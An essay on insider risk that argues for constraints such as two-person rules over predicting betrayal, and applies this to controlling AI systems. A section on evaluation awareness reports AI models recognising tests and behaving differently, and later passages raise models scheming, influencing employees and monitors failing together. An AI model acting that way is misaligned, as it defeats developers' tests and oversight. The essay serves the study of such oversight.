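# Designing oversight that does not rely on valid warning signs

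## Warning signs and why some designs do without them

Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's secrets, materials or computer systems will use that access to do harm. Banks and armies have always faced it, and it matters most where insiders have access to something dangerous. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. AI systems have begun to pose the same problem, because companies now let them write and run software and work with confidential data.

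A trusted actor is a person or AI system with access that it could use to do serious harm. "Trusted" here means only that someone granted the access, not that the actor deserves it.

An organisation can try to predict which trusted actor will betray it, or it can arrange the work so that a single betrayal does little harm, whoever commits it. Vetting, lie-detector tests and monitoring staff for odd behaviour mostly serve the first strategy. They rely on warning signs, which are things people can observe beforehand and take as evidence that an actor will misuse its access, such as a failed lie-detector test or a string of furious emails to a supervisor. A warning sign is valid if it separates future offenders from everyone else well enough to act on. That standard is very hard to meet for serious betrayals, largely for statistical reasons.

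### Why rare betrayals are hard to forecast

The base rate is the share of a group that will offend. A test's sensitivity is the share of offenders it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent people it passes. A security officer assessing a flagged employee needs to know the test's predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are offenders. The predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the test, and it can be tiny even when the test is fairly good.

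The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assesses whether the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, could screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. In one hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies, and the test is set to flag 8 of the 10. At that setting, it would also flag 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%. Of the 1,606 people flagged, only about one in 200 would be a spy.

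The general formula is:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.84 and a base rate of 0.001, the predictive value is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%. If the same test were given to a group in which half the people were guilty, as might be true of a handful of suspects after a theft, the predictive value would be 83%, because there would be far fewer innocent people for each guilty one. For half of the flagged employees in the committee's example to be spies, the rate of false alarms would have to fall by a factor of 200, from 16% to 0.08%.

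Examiners can make the test less suspicious, and the committee worked that case too.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged, of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged, of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 84% | 99.6% |
| Predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies keep their access. A test that passed everyone would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

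Both columns overstate how well the polygraph would perform in screening. The committee assumed a more accurate test than the research supports. Its accuracy estimates came from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about a known event. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to anyone, and the committee expected the test to be less accurate for these. The true base rate may well be lower than one in 1,000 too. If only one of the 10,000 people were a spy, the same test would flag about 2,000 people for every spy it caught.

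One option is to retest the 1,606 people who failed. Suppose the second test is exactly as good as the first and its mistakes are entirely independent. On average it would flag 6.4 of the remaining spies and 256 loyal employees, so about one in 40 of those flagged would be a spy, but the two tests together would miss 3.6 of the original 10 spies. Doctors do screen this way, with a rough first test and a much more accurate second one. The National Research Council found no such second test for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining the polygraph with other screening methods.

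The discussion so far leaves out that a spy, unlike a disease, has a reason to avoid detection. The committee was concerned that the people with the strongest motive and the most resources might learn to defeat the test, which would make it least sensitive for the employees who matter most. Bunn and Sagan recall that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his lie-detector tests. One case cannot establish a rate, but it shows that the people who pass can include a spy.

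### Signs found in past cases

Colleagues may notice warning signs better than machines do. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by researchers from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which American insiders set out to sabotage an employer or harm a particular person through the employer's computer systems. The researchers started from the damage and traced each case backwards. They found that 80% of the insiders had worried somebody beforehand, and that in 97% of those cases people at work had noticed. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examined 30 of the 49 cases and reported that 97% of these saboteurs had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers for concerning behaviour.

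The two 97% figures measure different things. Across the larger set of cases, the behaviour of roughly 78% of insiders had worried people at work (80% of cases, times 97%). Selection probably explains some of the gap, because Moore and colleagues chose the 30 cases whose files held enough information for their purposes, and fuller files are more likely to mention earlier trouble.

Either way, the 97% figure is a sensitivity, with no specificity to go with it. The concerning behaviours included drug use and violence, but also lateness, mood swings, poor hygiene and breaches of the dress code. Nobody counted the employees who came in late or quarrelled with a colleague and never sabotaged anything. Suppose, for illustration, that one innocent employee in five draws such concern at some point. In a workforce of 10,000 with 10 saboteurs, the sign would pick out all or nearly all of the saboteurs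 along with about 2,000 other people, and the predictive value would be back near one in 200. If only one innocent employee in fifty drew such concern, it would be about one in 22. An employer cannot learn from the study which rate applies to its own workforce, and Moore and colleagues warn that their findings do not generalise with any confidence to other cases.

Some signs, such as threats to wreck the company, must be rarer among loyal employees than among saboteurs. But Keeney and colleagues found direct threats in only 20% of sabotage cases, and in 31% someone else knew something of the insider's plans, intentions or activities. An employer who waits for either sign alone will miss most offenders.

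MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, centres its insider-risk work on comparing known offenders with the rest of the workforce. Its behavioural scientists call a trait or behaviour an "indicator" only if known offenders show it and it statistically distinguishes them from other employees. Heavy drinking and narcissism do not qualify, even if they recur across dozens of offenders, because both are common among people who never offend. Similarly, an employee stealing files for a competitor does many of the same things on the network as one legitimately sending files to a client. MITRE says most practitioners who think they are using indicators are using behaviours taken from individual cases. Even a true indicator may have no practical use, since many are hard to observe without questioning the employee.

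Collecting the comparison data is hard. In *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, Greitzer and Ferryman point out that normal and malicious behaviour overlap heavily, that base rates are difficult to find, and that researchers seldom know who the offenders are in real workplace data. One workaround is to add known offenders to the data. In a demonstration they describe, researchers added writing by six notorious people, among them Ames, the Revolutionary War traitor Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler, to the emails of 167 ordinary senders. Software that scored word use for personality traits ranked the six at or very near the top for traits such as neuroticism. Greitzer and Ferryman offer this as an illustration of method. They rightly concede that the planted texts differed obviously from the emails in format and era, and the result doesn't show that the software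 could tell a disloyal office worker from a loyal one.

The FBI tried to predict malicious insiders from data and, by one official's account, failed. *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013), quotes a news article in which the official, named Reidy, calls the resulting system "statistically worse than random" and says organisations should begin with deterrence instead. The remark comes with no figures, and several of Schneier's readers objected that anyone with a system reliably worse than chance could do the opposite of what it recommends. It is safer to read the remark as an official's testimony that the system was useless than as a measurement.

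Organisations also fail to act on signs that really are alarming. Nidal Hasan, the US Army major who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, had for years defended suicide bombing to his peers and supervisors. Yet every officer evaluation he received was positive. Bunn and Sagan trace this partly to incentives, because removing an officer took a lot of tedious work and the army wanted to keep people with his psychiatric training. Better statistics would not have changed those incentives.

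### AI models that recognise a test

Developers also screen AI models before release by placing them in staged situations and looking for deception or sabotage. They treat good behaviour in these tests as evidence that the model will behave well in use. That evidence is weaker if the model can tell that the situation is staged, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a study by the policy institute IAPS, leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability.

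Anthropic took up the problem in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the report found that in some scenarios models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, and that they may do so more often than researchers can detect. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real internal work. It also intends to maintain arguments for safety that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

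The Risk Report holds that evaluation awareness only partially undermines the company's assessments of its models' aims. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, answers that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerous. That seems right. The developer loses little when a harmless model spots a test, because the model would have behaved acceptably anyway, but a model with harmful aims has a reason to behave well only when it is being tested. The polygraph has the same weakness against a trained spy. Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous aims among AI models, so even a test with known sensitivity and specificity would not have a known predictive value.

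### What signs can still do

Many researchers in personnel security still use behavioural signs, with good reason. In an example from the National Research Council's committee, an employee who fails the polygraph is about five times as likely to be a spy as the average colleague, but the chance is still only one in 200. That is far too low to justify dismissing someone, though it may be high enough to justify checking a file. Where the sign is heavy drinking or despair, asking whether the person needs help is worthwhile even if there was never any threat. The committee took a similar view: if agencies screen with the polygraph at all, a failed test should start a detailed inquiry and should not by itself decide anyone's career. It accepted that testing might deter spies or draw out confessions, but that benefit depends on what people believe about the machine. The committee knew of no evidence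 that a real polygraph draws out confessions more readily than an inert box that the examinee believes is a polygraph.

Moore and colleagues also recommend responding to disgruntled staff early and supportively. Nearly all of the saboteurs in their cases had been through a stressful event before the attack, and these events included reprimands, demotions and other sanctions. This finding, too, comes only from offenders, but it suggests that an employer who punishes someone over a weak warning sign may create the grievance it feared.

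The National Research Council worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions around staff who had passed it. Bunn and Sagan think screening is worth having, but insist that a facility needs measures against insider theft even when its manager believes every employee is trustworthy.

Measures of that kind belong to the second strategy, which is to arrange the work so that less depends on the forecast. They are constraints, which limit what an actor can do, whatever it wants. An employer might require two people for a dangerous act, or give each worker only the access that the job needs. In 26% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, insiders were able to attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled their access. An employer can close each account on the day its owner leaves without judging whether that person is angry. The rule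 covers all 10,000 employees, so nobody has to find the 10, though it also inconveniences the loyal 9,990. For AI systems, this strategy is called AI control, which means keeping the systems safe to use even if they have harmful aims that nobody has detected.

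## What it means for safety not to depend on intent

Designs that do not rely on warning signs still rest on assumptions about what an actor can reach and what it can do, but not about what it wants. For example, an employer who closes every departing employee's account assumes that they have no other way into the system and cannot break back in.

### Two kinds of safety claim

Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, each able to pay out $1 million before anyone would notice. One clerk will steal the whole million and the other 999 are honest, so the expected loss per clerk is $1,000. If the bank calls that acceptable, it is making a forecast-based claim, because the figure depends on an estimate of how many clerks are thieves. With ten thieves, the expected loss per clerk would be $10,000.

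Now suppose the payment system limits each clerk to $5,000 in total payments until a colleague has checked the accounts. A clerk acting alone can then steal at most $5,000. This second claim is intent-independent because it holds however many of the clerks are dishonest.

Let i be an actor's intention, a its access and k its ability, meaning its knowledge and skill. H(i, a, k) is the expected harm from such an actor, P(i) is the probability of intention i, and t is the most harm the organisation will tolerate.

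Forecast-based claim: the sum over all i of P(i) × H(i, a, k) ≤ t

Intent-independent claim: the maximum over all i of H(i, a, k) ≤ t

The intent-independent claim has no P(i) term, so nobody has to estimate it. The claim still depends on access and ability. If the bank gives a clerk a second account, or hires one who can rewrite the payment system, the $5,000 limit may no longer hold. H is also still an expected value, so the claim allows for locks that occasionally fail.

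Cryptographers have long worked this way. The textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001) advises designers to assume nothing about an adversary's strategy, and says that only assumptions about the adversary's computing ability are justified.

In AI safety, both kinds of claim appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines one type as arguing that an AI system will not pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so". This is a forecast because it depends on what the system will choose. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) writes a similar claim as a probability, P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme), where scheming means covertly pursuing harmful aims. It concludes that a safety case cannot yet rest mainly on showing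 that this probability is low, because researchers hardly agree on how to argue this strongly, or on whether it can be done. It would use such arguments only to support arguments that the system is unable to do the harm or that controls would stop it.

An actor can do harm without malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that US government definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so they include careless employees as well as coerced ones. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice, describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The robbers held one bank official's family and kidnapped another's wife, then made the two men, who both had keys to the vault, help them steal £26.5 million. Vetting the officials for greed or disloyalty would not have helped. A safety claim that does not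 depend on intent has to cover anything the actor might try, on anyone's behalf.

### Five kinds of safeguard

In January 2019 a court convicted a man of deleting 23 of his former employer's virtual servers. The company had fired him for poor performance, and it lost important contracts because of the deletions. *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter on computer security by the Google engineers Adkins, Huska and Barnason, uses the case as an example of a disgruntled insider. An employer can guard against a loss like this in five ways.

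| Safeguard | In the server case | Works on | Does it limit harm under the worst intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Refuse access to people who seem likely to misuse it | Motive | No |
| Deterrence | Threaten prosecution | Motive | No |
| Detecting harmful acts | Raise an alarm when someone deletes a server | Opportunity | Only if someone can stop the act in time |
| Blocking acts | Close the account, or require a second person's approval for deletions | Opportunity | Yes, for the acts it blocks |
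| Capping the damage | Keep backups that the man cannot reach | Size of the loss | Yes, down to the cap |

Detectives consider whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies these three headings to both AI models and the staff who work with them. It defines means as the technical capabilities needed to cause a harm, motive as an inclination to cause it, and opportunity as the chance to do so undetected, given the safeguards in place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment of AI agents at four companies, sorts its evidence about the agents under the same headings. Capping fits none of the three neatly, because the man with the grudge still has his chance to delete the servers, but the company loses a few hours of work instead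 of its contracts.

None of the five safeguards removes an actor's means of causing harm. A claim that the actor lacks the means is also independent of intent, because a model that cannot write working malware cannot do so whatever its intent. But such claims expire as models become more capable, and Delaney and colleagues expect them to erode faster than any other kind.

Detection limits harm by itself only if the response is faster than the act. Someone who reviews the access logs on Friday cannot prevent a deletion that happened on Monday. The review might stop the person responsible from doing it again, and the prospect of review might deter them in the first place, but deterrence depends on what they fear. Likewise, software that monitors an AI model works as a block if it can hold up an action until someone approves it, but if it files a report the next morning, the harm may already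 have happened.

Capping also has limits. A company can restore deleted servers from a backup, but it can't take back a design once a competitor has seen it. In 2019, US prosecutors charged a General Electric engineer with stealing files so that he and a partner in China could make cheap versions of the company's turbomachines. Backups don't help once such files have left the company, so it has to rely on having limited how many of them any one engineer could open.

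Adkins and colleagues list six measures that they have found particularly effective against insiders, and screening is not among them. Three are blocks: giving each person the fewest privileges the job requires, routing changes through automated systems so that insiders don't hold broad access, and requiring more than one person to authorise sensitive acts. Making employees record a reason for opening sensitive data, and auditing the logs afterwards, mostly serve to detect and deter. The ability to recover from a destructive act is a cap. Screening may be missing because the chapter is for people who design computer systems, not those who hire staff, but the list still shows how much an organisation can do before assessing anyone's character.

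Pistillo and colleagues propose a more mixed set of measures for AI models in government. They would test how likely a model is to misuse its access (screening), monitor it in use and promptly block any misuse it attempts (detection and blocking), and add controls that prevent harm from models that get past both.

A safety case can leave out motive if its claim does not depend on the AI's intent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the safety case for a company called RobotCorp with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors of malign behaviour. The comparison found that the RobotCorp case covers capability and opportunity but has little on motivation. It also found a more serious gap, since the case omits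 the possibility that the AI could influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. A worst-case estimate has to count the people an AI system can persuade as part of its access.

### When threats work

Deterrence is cheap, and it probably prevents a good deal of ordinary wrongdoing. To see why it still fails the test, suppose an actor gains b from a forbidden act if nobody sees it, loses d if an inspector catches it, and gets nothing by behaving. Inspectors check with probability p, and a check always exposes the act. The expected payoff from offending is:

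(1 − p) × b − p × d

Offending stops being profitable when this is zero or less, which happens when:

p ≥ b ÷ (b + d)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state tempted to violate an arms-control treaty. If b is 1 and the punishment d is 9, inspectors need to check only 10% of the time, and if d rises to 99, only 1%. This makes deterrence attractive to an organisation that cannot afford many inspectors.

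But b and d depend on what the actor wants. An actor who fears no punishment has a d of zero, which raises the threshold to 100%. Even then, the threat of punishment does not deter the actor, so the inspector has to block the act by catching the actor in time. The worst possible intention includes a d of zero, as with the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his airliner in 2015 and died with his passengers.

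Less extreme cases are common. Adkins and colleagues warn that attackers do not always fear being caught, particularly if they work for a government that will refuse to extradite them, and that political activists often claim credit in public. *Deterrence and Perception* adds that some people may see a punishment as a reward. For someone who wants to be caught, d is negative and the threshold exceeds 100%, so no rate of inspection is enough. Nobody knows what d would be for an AI model.

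The formula also assumes that an offender who is caught loses the gain. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses a version in which the offender keeps the gain and pays a penalty, so the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. The two versions agree if the penalty equals b + d. The second shows more clearly that no rate of inspection can deter an offender if the penalty is smaller than the gain.

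Deterrence also depends on how likely the actor believes an inspection is, and a practised offender may be able to predict inspections better than the average rate would allow. Avenhaus considers ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the model's recommended inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual figures came close to this, yet the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking.

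False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they penalize people who comply. Avenhaus extends the model to include them. If an innocent actor is falsely accused with probability α and loses f when that happens, the threshold rises to (b + αf) ÷ (b + d). With the earlier figures of b = 1 and d = 9, the 16% false-alarm rate from the National Research Council's polygraph example, and a loss of 5 for the falsely accused, the required chance of catching an offender rises from 10% to 18%.

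So far the inspectors have had no choices, but they have motives too. Suppose an inspector loses 1 point for each check and gains 20 for each offender caught. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of people offend. In the standard equilibrium, the offending rate settles at exactly 5% whatever the penalty, because inspectors check less often when the penalty is harsher. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the game's central paradox. In their simulations, where finite populations of citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, high penalties do suppress crime. So do penalties barely above the gain from crime, while intermediate ones work worst. I would not use such a model to set real penalties, but it shows that deterrence can depend on the inspectors' motives as well as the offender's fear of punishment.

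A block can also deter. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* defines deterring as persuading an adversary that he is better off not acting, because he would probably fail or because he would lose too much even if he succeeded. A locked vault discourages thieves who expect to fail and still obstructs one who tries anyway, whereas the threat of prison does nothing more once a thief has decided to ignore it.

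### Hume's knave and Madison's rival offices

The idea of designing for bad actors is much older than computers. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. The writers argued that liberty would otherwise depend on the goodwill of rulers, which they considered no security at all.

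Hume found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He explained this partly by arguing that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, but a party man can count on his party's approval for whatever serves its interests. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the assembly acts as if it had no honest members. A designer can therefore plan for knaves without believing that most people are knaves, just as an employer can require two signatures without accusing anyone.

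Hume assumes that the knave is greedy and ambitious, and proposes to govern him through those interests. In the terms of the formulas, Hume replaces the average over intentions with a single assumed intention, which doesn't cover worse actors such as a fanatic or a suicidal official. His main example depends even more on motives. He observes that the House of Commons had the power to take over the whole constitution, but held back because the crown could sway the majority by handing out offices, with help from the "honest and disinterested part of the house". The Commons had both the ability and the access to take over, and was restrained only by its members' wishes.

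Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume. James Madison (1788) applied the same idea to the design of government offices in *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and rival interests must make up for "the defect of better motives". He argued that each office should check the others, and that each officeholder needs both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment.

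The means are blocks, such as a veto. The personal motives bring back intent, this time that of the person doing the checking. Madison feared that an absolute veto might not be used firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. A design can thus avoid relying on the intent of the person it restrains but still rely on the good conduct, or at least the rivalry, of someone else. Madison tried to protect that rivalry by keeping the branches apart. Ideally, the members of each branch would have little say in appointing members of the others and would not depend on them for their pay.

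### The argument and what it needs

The case for relying on constraints has five premises:

1. The organisation has no valid warning signs for the betrayals it most fears.
2. It can identify the acts that would do serious harm.
3. It can put each of those acts beyond the reach of any one actor.
4. The remaining safeguards will not fail together.
5. The protection is worth its price.

If all five premises hold, the organisation should base its safety on constraints rather than on forecasts of who will betray it. The first premise, the lack of valid warning signs, is the reason to look for an alternative to forecasting. The next three make it true that safety does not depend on intent, and the last makes that claim worth acting on.

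**Valid signs are lacking.** This premise allows that some signs have value, but holds that the available ones leave too much danger behind, even for an organisation willing to act on weak evidence. A laboratory guarding against a catastrophe might be ready to dismiss all 1,606 employees who failed the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, but two of the ten spies would still be at work. The premise would be false if someone found an affordable sign that missed very few offenders and wrongly flagged few enough loyal staff to be usable.

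**The dangerous acts can be identified.** Where the danger is obvious, acts are easier to classify than people, since opening a vault is sensitive whoever does it. Open-ended work is harder to classify, because the same change to a program might be a repair or sabotage. The list of dangerous acts has to be complete enough that a hostile actor cannot find a serious omission. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that covering enough of the ways an AI system might defect "may prove very challenging". An organisation can instead forbid everything it has not expressly permitted, but then it has to know that the permitted acts are harmless, both individually and in combination.

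**Each act can be put beyond one actor's reach.** The actor must be unable to switch off the constraint but still able to do the job. The constraint must also limit totals, because a clerk who can take $5,000 per payment, with no overall cap, can take $1 million in 200 payments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm by themselves, and high-stakes settings, where they can. In these terms, the premise is that the organisation can make every actor's job low-stakes.

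It also has to stay true as ability grows. In the formula, more ability can only widen what an actor with the worst intention could do, so a limit established for one model has to be established again for its successor. Delaney and colleagues think that relying solely on controls to restrain a powerful AI model with harmful aims would be fragile, and that arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run. They may be right about the long run, but their objection does not supply the missing evidence about motives, and until someone does, a forecast based on motives is fragile too.

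**The remaining safeguards will not fail together.** Whatever corrupts the actor must not also corrupt or disable the check. In Belfast, the robbers coerced both keyholders at once, so the second man could not act as a check on the first. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a similar danger with AI, where a model and the watchdog models monitoring it could all misbehave at the same moment if they observe the same triggering input. Establishing this premise requires looking for causes of failure that the safeguards share, as well as counting the safeguards.

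An organisation can limit the harm from betrayal without knowing the base rate, but it needs some idea of the base rate to decide whether the limit is worth the cost. Suppose a constraint prevents every betrayal and costs $1,000 a year in lost time for each of 10,000 employees, or $10 million in all. If ten employees would otherwise offend each year, the constraint breaks even when the average betrayal costs $1 million. If only one would, the average betrayal must cost $10 million. How accurate the estimate of the base rate must be depends on the stakes. If a single betrayal would cost $1 billion, the constraint breaks even at one offender a century, so a very rough estimate is enough.

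## The two-person rule

A two-person rule is the most familiar way to prevent one person from carrying out a dangerous act alone. It requires two authorised people, each able to notice and stop a wrong act by the other. Soldiers, bankers and computer administrators use the rule, under names such as two-person control, dual authorisation and the "four eyes" principle. It binds senior people as well as junior ones. In banking, for example, it keeps the bank's president from lending himself money off the books, according to Lawlor's *Securing your People*, a set of university lecture notes on computer security.

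### Applying the rule to a large payment

Suppose a bank owes a builder $2 million and wants two officers to approve the payment. The bank first identifies what it wants to protect, the money in its accounts, and then lists the acts that need two people. The list must include releasing any payment above a threshold, say $100,000, as well as raising the threshold, changing a supplier's account number and appointing a new approver. An officer who could do any of these alone might be able to take the money without a colleague's honest approval.

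Both officers must know enough to recognise a wrong payment. The second officer needs to see the contract and the invoice, and to get the builder's account number from somewhere other than the colleague who typed it in. An officer who sees only the amount cannot tell the builder's account from a thief's. Either officer must also be able to stop the payment. The money must not move until both have approved, and a refusal must stand even if the other officer is the boss.

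Pedersen reduces the design of a two-person rule to three questions: what threatens the asset, how the organisation should design the control around that threat, and how it knows that the people who operate the control are protecting their own access from misuse.

The threat depends on who wants the asset. Pedersen notes that a petty thief has burglary tools and some crude tricks, while a government has time, money and national resources. A bank that fears only a clerk with gambling debts might be content with two approvals, but one that fears an organised gang has to consider that the gang may target both officers, as robbers did with the keyholders in the Northern Bank and Brink's-Mat robberies.

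Protecting access means guarding against carelessness as well as treachery. If two officers share their passwords to save time, either can make a payment alone. Employers also try to protect access by screening both officers for reliability, but this again relies on predicting how people will behave.

An organisation can build the rule into its equipment or leave it to procedure. Pedersen calls these engineered and human implementations, and counts administrative steps as human. Payment software is an engineered implementation if it holds the $2 million until two officers have logged in and approved the payment. A memo telling officers to consult a colleague before large payments is an administrative step, and works only if they obey it.

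Pedersen describes a mostly administrative procedure for opening a credit union in the morning. One employee goes in alone and checks the building while another watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The first comes out to give an all-clear sign, then goes back in and locks the door. The second then unlocks it and follows. If a robber is waiting inside, the first employee can't open the vault without the second, who can call the police.

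The two-person rule is harder to skip when equipment enforces it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, an entry in a catalogue of security measures, calls for two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs before anyone enters a highly sensitive area such as a safe. A lock can fully enforce that requirement, but it can't control what the two people do inside or ensure that either would recognise a wrong act.

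Potter, Bellovin and Nieh tried to build some of that understanding into ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system for computer administrators that Pedersen also describes. The second administrator repeats the first one's change on a clone of the system instead of approving it, and the software accepts the change only if the two results match. The researchers asked test users to plant a back door, or hidden way in, without telling them what kind. The users chose different kinds and put them in different places, so ISE-T detected every one. The test involved no colluding pairs, and the system alone would not stop two administrators who had agreed on the same change. A bank could apply the idea by having both officers enter the builder's account number and the amount from their own copies of the invoice.

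### Separated duties, witnesses and audits

Bankers often call the two-person rule "segregation of duties", and Pedersen treats the terms as equivalent. He quotes a US bank regulator's definition, under which duties are segregated when a transaction takes two or more people to complete. That definition covers two arrangements that protect against different risks.

When duties are separated in the narrower sense, different people do successive steps. A manager signs the builder's contract, an engineer confirms that the work is finished, and an accountant sends the money. This protects well against a false invoice, because the engineer will report that nobody built anything. But each person does their step alone, so the accountant can still send the $2 million to the wrong account. Under a two-person rule, two people examine the same step before it takes effect.

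A witness who watches the accountant send the money can testify later, which may discourage theft. But the accountant can still steal if the payment doesn't require the witness's consent. An auditor arrives after the payment, when the money may have left the country.

| Arrangement | What the second person does | Can a dishonest accountant send the money alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Checks the same payment and can stop it | No |
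| Separated duties | Does an earlier or later step | Yes, if nobody else checks the release |
| Witness | Watches the payment | Yes |
| Audit | Reviews the payment afterwards | Yes |

The same procedure can fall into different rows depending on what the second person knows and can do. A common example of a two-person rule is requiring two bank officials to sign a large cashier's cheque. Pedersen finds the example unsatisfying because it leaves out what the signatures are supposed to protect. If the second official knows only that a colleague wants a signature, they can do little more than witness the signing.

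### Bullion safes and safe-deposit boxes

Pedersen found a version of the two-person rule in a robbery of 1855, though some writers trace the rule to Cold War missile crews. Three firms were sending gold worth £12,000 from London to Paris. The South-Eastern Railway carried it in safes, by train to Folkestone and then by ship to Boulogne. Each safe had two locks with different keys. According to Pedersen, the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone, so that nobody could open a safe on the train.

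When officials weighed the boxes in Boulogne, one was about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two were slightly heavier. Nobody knew who had done it until a career criminal confessed sixteen months later. One of his contacts inside the railway had given him a wax impression of the London key. He had taken an impression of the Folkestone key himself, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

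The locks worked as their makers intended. Pedersen blames the administrative side, which let insiders help the thief without anyone noticing. Two keys require two people only while different people hold them, and copying let one man carry both. According to an 1859 account that Pedersen also cites, the company gave its London agent, its Folkestone agent and the ship's captain both keys each. If that is right, any of the three could have opened the safes alone, and the second lock did not enforce a two-person rule.

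In an 1878 case from Pittsburgh, a safe-deposit customer named Pollock lost the contents of his box. After business hours, reaching them required both his key and a company key to the vault, but during the day the vault stood open and the key to the box was enough. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the company had failed to take ordinary care.

In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys to a safe deposit box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a key to a box they had rented out, and never to leave an open vault without an attendant. It also recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault. If the vault had a time lock, which stays shut until a set hour, a second person was to confirm the hour chosen. Staff were to return each box to its place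 while the renter was present.

The committee worried mainly about liability. A company that followed the advice could defend itself against a customer who claimed that jewels had vanished, whether or not the claim was honest. The rule therefore protected innocent attendants as well as the jewels.

By 1914, one company was telling the courts that each of its safe-deposit boxes opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the renter and the other by the company. Renter and company make an unusually good pair, because renters have little reason to help the staff steal their own property. The arrangement is closer to Madison's rival offices than to two colleagues who work side by side under the same manager.

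### No-lone zones

A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component, which is a part that could contribute to an unauthorised launch if tampered with. The U.S. Air Force (2020) calls its current rule the two-person concept. Its nuclear weapons safety regulation defines this as requiring "the presence at all times of at least two authorized persons". Both must have passed reliability screening, know the task and its safety and security requirements, and be "capable of promptly detecting an incorrect act or improper procedure". A separate clause requires them to take immediate steps to prevent or stop such an act.

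A technician's partner must therefore be able to follow the repair. A guard who can see every movement but cannot tell maintenance from sabotage does not qualify. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which covers all the US services, requires the same for any operation with a nuclear weapon unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. It also requires the services to use as few people as the operation allows, so the second person's presence is justified only if they are useful as a check. The Department of Defense (2024) still requires safety rules to follow that manual.

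The U.S. Air Force defines violations of the two-person rule by opportunity, regardless of intent. Personnel must report a violation if they find that a lone person in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with something, meaning the time and physical proximity needed to do it. Spending ten minutes alone beside a warhead is therefore a violation, even if the person only reads a newspaper. Partners may lose sight of each other for a moment if neither has enough time or is close enough to touch anything critical. A person may use a lavatory inside the zone if at least two other qualified people remain and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

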